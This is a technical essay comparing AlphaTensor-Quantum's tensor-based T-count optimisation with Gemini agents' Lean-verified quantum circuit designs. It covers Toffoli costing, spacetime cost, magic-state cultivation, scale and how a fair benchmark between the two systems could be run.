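If each Toffoli gate counts as two T gates, as in AlphaTensor-Quantum, the final circuit is 3% worse than the one it replaced. The two circuits break even at about 2.27 T gates per Toffoli gate. The difference comes from the inner-product block, which uses 2r + 2 T gates for r products. Using r separate ANDs counts as 4r T gates at four per Toffoli gate but only 2r at two, so the block is always two T gates worse at the lower rate. The saving over the 2018 baseline changes much less, from about 290-fold to 260-fold, because the testable circuit becomes the best one at that rate.

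The savings in the three scientific simulations depend less on how many T gates are counted per Toffoli or AND. Their baselines are Toffoli counts multiplied by four, so multiplying by two instead would halve them. The new circuits' T-counts would also halve if they came entirely from ANDs. In the worst case, with no ANDs, the reported savings would fall to 5.9-fold for fusion, 4.1-fold for photochemistry and 1.2-fold for cytochrome P450. The true figures are probably much closer to the reported ones. In photochemistry, for example, the rotations between walk steps account for only 76 of about 30,200 T gates per step, and most of the rest are used to copy and compare numbers, which circuits usually do with ANDs.

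AlphaTensor-Quantum's gadgets save fewer T gates when each Toffoli gate counts as four T gates, the rate used for the agents' circuits, instead of two. Its circuit for multiplication in GF(2¹⁰) has 196 T gates without gadgets. With gadgets, it has 46 Toffoli gates, which count as 92 T gates at AlphaTensor-Quantum's own rate and 184 at the agents' rate. The saving therefore falls from more than half to 6%.

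Whether conventional T-count optimisation is worthwhile can even depend on how many T gates each Toffoli gate counts as. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* starts from a GF(2¹⁰) circuit with 33 Toffoli gates, or 231 T gates in their direct form, and reduces it to 157 T gates. But the original 33 Toffoli gates count as only 132 T gates at four each, or 66 at two each. The optimised circuit is better only if a Toffoli gate counts as more than about 4.8 T gates. According to the same study, building such multipliers directly from Toffoli gates may take fewer resources overall.

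### Counting the qubits

Multiplying the number of T gates by the number of qubits changes the results most for circuits with many internal Hadamard gates. The benchmark circuit for the quantum Fourier transform starts with five qubits and 67 T gates, for a spacetime cost of 335. Replacing its Hadamard gates lets an optimiser reduce the T gates to 53, but raises the number of qubits to 43. If all of those qubits have to be available at once, the spacetime cost is 2,279, almost seven times the original.

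Ruiz and colleagues suggest that their method could optimise measures other than the T-count. Changing the weight given to a gadget would only require a different reward. Optimising the number of qubits would be harder because, before the game starts, the compiler sets how many Hadamard gates to replace, and no move can change that number, so the search would need to include the compilation step.

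### Which machines each measure suits

Shirobokov and colleagues chose the spacetime cost for a machine that uses a flat surface code and supplies magic states at a fixed rate. On such a machine, Clifford gates take no extra time because the compiler can absorb them into the measurements that carry out the T gates. The running time depends on the T-count, and the size of the machine depends on the number of qubits. AlphaTensor-Quantum's measure therefore suits the same machine if it has spare qubits and only time matters.

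Multiplying the two numbers also discourages extreme designs. A circuit can often save T gates by keeping many extra copies of its data, or save qubits by repeatedly recalculating intermediate results. A search that minimised only one number could greatly increase the other.

A machine with several magic-state factories can apply many T gates at once, so its running time depends more on T-depth, the number of successive layers of T gates, than on the total number of T gates. Gidney and colleagues give addition as an example. Adders that pass a carry from one column to the next need fewer T gates than "lookahead" adders, which compute the carries in parallel, so designers expected the first kind to run faster. With enough magic states, the lookahead adder could be faster. Shirobokov and colleagues suggest minimising the number of qubits multiplied by T-depth for such machines, but neither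 system has been tested on that goal.

Early machines will probably be shorter of qubits than of time, but spacetime cost, the product of qubits and T gates, can hide how many qubits a circuit needs. A circuit with 100 qubits and 10¹⁰ T gates has the same spacetime cost as one with 10,000 qubits and 10⁸ T gates, but only the first fits on a machine with 1,000 qubits. Crichigno and Flammia have their evaluators report each resource separately, partly because a combined score can lead a search to trade one resource for another. Separate figures seem better for published results too, since readers can then apply their own weights.

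Some designs would store idle qubits in a more compact code than active ones. The spacetime cost would then overstate the resources needed for the photochemistry circuit, which stores 234 particles in 5,616 qubits but applies each interaction to only two particles at a time.

### The effect of cheaper magic states

Magic-state cultivation, which grows one magic state instead of refining a batch, weakens the case for counting only T gates. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) describes it as one of the most resource-efficient known ways to make T states. As T gates require fewer resources, the extra qubits and CNOT gates in AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits matter more. The spacetime cost includes the qubits but, like the T count, leaves out the CNOT gates.

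Cultivation also affects how many T states a Toffoli gate takes. It normally produces individual T states, as does code-switching, another method covered by *A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026). Code-switching makes the state in a 15-qubit code that allows T gates to act directly, then transfers it to a seven-qubit code. If these T states are accurate enough to use as they are, a Toffoli gate takes four of them, which matches the agents' figure. AlphaTensor-Quantum's figure of two is based on a factory that makes CCZ states.

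The required accuracy depends on the length of the program. At the standard noise level, Gidney and colleagues estimate an error rate of two in a billion for their best cultivated states, and halving the noise reduces it to four in 100 billion. Multiplying these rates by the number of T gates gives the expected number of faulty T gates in one run:

| Circuit | T gates | Faults at standard noise | Faults at half the noise |
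|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 3,698 | 0.000007 | 0.0000001 |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Photochemistry | 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 200 | 4 |
| Fusion, average run | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 212 | 4 |

Gidney and colleagues suspect that cultivation will eventually make distillation unnecessary in practice. For photochemistry and fusion simulations, that would require noise well below half the standard level. Until then, a machine would have to refine the cultivated states further, and a CCZ factory would be a natural way to do so. The figure of four therefore probably suits short programs on early machines, while a figure near two may suit the large simulations. Researchers are also working on cultivating multi-qubit magic states directly, which could change the figure again.

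How much cultivation will save is still uncertain. The final measurement is unrealistic, and many simulations, including those by Mehta and colleagues, replace the T state with a Clifford state that is easier to simulate. Some exact simulations have given different results.

### Comparing size

The largest tensor that Ruiz and colleagues optimised had 72 qubits, while the agents' photochemistry circuit has 6,033. A tensor for 6,033 qubits would have 2.2 × 10¹¹ entries, compared with about 373,000 for 72 qubits, and replacing the Hadamard gates would make it even larger. A game in AlphaTensor-Quantum's main setting also ends after 250 moves, whereas one walk step of the photochemistry circuit has about 30,000 T gates.

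This comparison exaggerates the difference in what the two searches achieved. The agents designed a walk step that the circuit repeats 3.3 million times, rather than choosing 10¹¹ T gates one by one, and 93% of the qubits only store the particles. A short program can describe a huge circuit, and a proof about one step can cover every repetition. AlphaTensor-Quantum can't use this shortcut because its tensor has to represent every T gate's contribution explicitly.

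The arcsine circuit better shows how finely the agents can design, since they worked out its 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates in detail. It is still larger than any circuit AlphaTensor-Quantum optimised in one piece, but conventional optimisers can handle circuits of this size. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* reduced a 192-qubit multiplier from 5,103 T gates to 3,729.

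### What each system can change

AlphaTensor-Quantum's restriction to exact circuits doesn't prevent it from finding a different algorithm. Karatsuba's method, for example, gives exactly the same product as long multiplication.

But the system couldn't have turned the 2018 arcsine circuit into the agents' version, because the two compute different functions. They round differently, and the older one has larger errors. An exact optimiser also couldn't have found the fusion circuit's shortcut, because the shortcut gives wrong results for states that the specification excludes.

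The agents' freedom depends on someone specifying what the program is for. AlphaTensor-Quantum needs only the circuit, which helps when the purpose is hard to express formally or when other parts of a program rely on the circuit's exact behaviour.

The agents' results are also less general than their method. Only the parallel-search theorems cover problems of every sufficiently large size. The arcsine proof is for 25-bit numbers, the photochemistry and cytochrome P450 proofs are each for one molecule, and the fusion proof holds for any proton positions but only for a fixed number of particles. AlphaTensor-Quantum's multipliers are similarly limited, since each works for only one finite field.

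### Setting up a new problem

To use AlphaTensor-Quantum on a new type of circuit, researchers compile the circuit into a tensor and train an agent. Compiling is mostly automatic, but Zen and colleagues say that training takes tens of thousands to several million steps. Their general agent doesn't need retraining, but they tested it only on small circuits.

AlphaTensor-Quantum mainly needs computing power to retrain for each new problem. The Gemini agents need no retraining, but they also use computing power, and experts have to spend time writing and checking a specification. Comparing the total resources each system needs requires knowing how much computing the agents used.

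Some of the expert work could become routine. In Crichigno and Flammia's system, an AI agent already helps to build and test the evaluator. The system also ties every score to a digital fingerprint of the evaluator, so all earlier solutions must be scored again if the rules change. Similar tests of a Lean specification could catch some mistakes, such as a cost rule that rates a deliberately wasteful circuit as efficient.

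### No direct test yet

Nobody seems to have published a test of the two systems on the same circuits, although the two papers share three authors. Shirobokov and colleagues cite AlphaTensor-Quantum only as an example of small-scale circuit synthesis.

The nearest comparison is in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization*, where two other language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5 mini, wrote programs to tune a conventional optimiser. The study used two sets of starting circuits for multiplication in GF(2^m), one from Vandaele and one from Khoruzhii and colleagues. The table gives T-counts without gadgets.

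| m | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Language models, Vandaele's circuits | Language models, Khoruzhii and colleagues' circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 49 | 59 |
| 6 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| 7 | 104 | 105 | 101 |
| 8 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 9 | 161 | 165 | 139 |
| 10 | 196 | 187 | 157 |

The result depends heavily on the starting circuit. For m = 9, the language models' result is worse than AlphaTensor-Quantum's from one start and much better from the other. AlphaTensor-Quantum started from long multiplication, so the table can't show which search method is stronger. Luck probably explains less of the difference than the starting circuit does, since seven separate runs on a larger multiplier (m = 16) all finished between 383 and 387 T gates.

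A fair test of DeepMind's two systems would use the same starting circuits, qubit limit and amount of computing for both, and would score Toffoli gates the same way. It would also run each system several times. Finite-field multiplication would be a good test case because it needs no Hadamard replacements. A multiplier uses 3m qubits, so AlphaTensor-Quantum could handle fields up to m = 20 without splitting the circuit.

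Prior knowledge would be harder to equalise. Gemini's training data almost certainly covered Karatsuba's method and may have included the better formulas from 2009, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum learns only from its games and artificial examples. The test should therefore include some operations with no published shortcut. It would also have to require exact circuits, which removes the agents' main advantage. A separate test with an error limit would be needed to measure how much allowing approximation helps.

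### Optimising the agents' circuits further

A T-count optimiser might shorten the agents' final circuits, but this is an open question. The agents searched for good designs, and their proofs don't show that the T-counts are minimal. The inner-product blocks in the arcsine circuit consist of T gates acting on XORs between two Hadamard gates, which is the kind of structure a signature tensor describes.

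The number of Hadamard gates makes it hard to optimize the whole arcsine circuit as one tensor. Each of the circuit's 776 ANDs contains at least one Hadamard gate, so the tensor could need hundreds of extra qubits. AlphaTensor-Quantum would have to split the circuit into many pieces. FastTODD could take larger pieces, though it might also find only circuits close to the agents' design.

Any extra qubits would also have to save enough T gates to justify adding them. If the arcsine circuit is already using all 100 of its qubits at that point, adding one is worthwhile only if it saves at least 37 T gates. The photochemistry circuit already has so many qubits that adding one is worthwhile if it saves about five T gates per walk step. Adding 60 would need to save only about 300 of the 30,200 T gates in each step.

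The large simulations are therefore the more promising target, provided an optimiser works on one subroutine at a time. About 80% of the T gates in a photochemistry walk step are used to select and copy the particles' coordinates. This task resembles unary iteration, where AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human designs but didn't beat them. Calculating 1/r, which takes 3,060 T gates per step, may leave more room for improvement.

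A shortened circuit would also need a new proof. Researchers could prove once in Lean that circuits with equal signature tensors are equal up to Clifford gates. Lean could then check each optimised block by comparing its tensor with the original block's, so the agents would not have to prove the whole simulation again.
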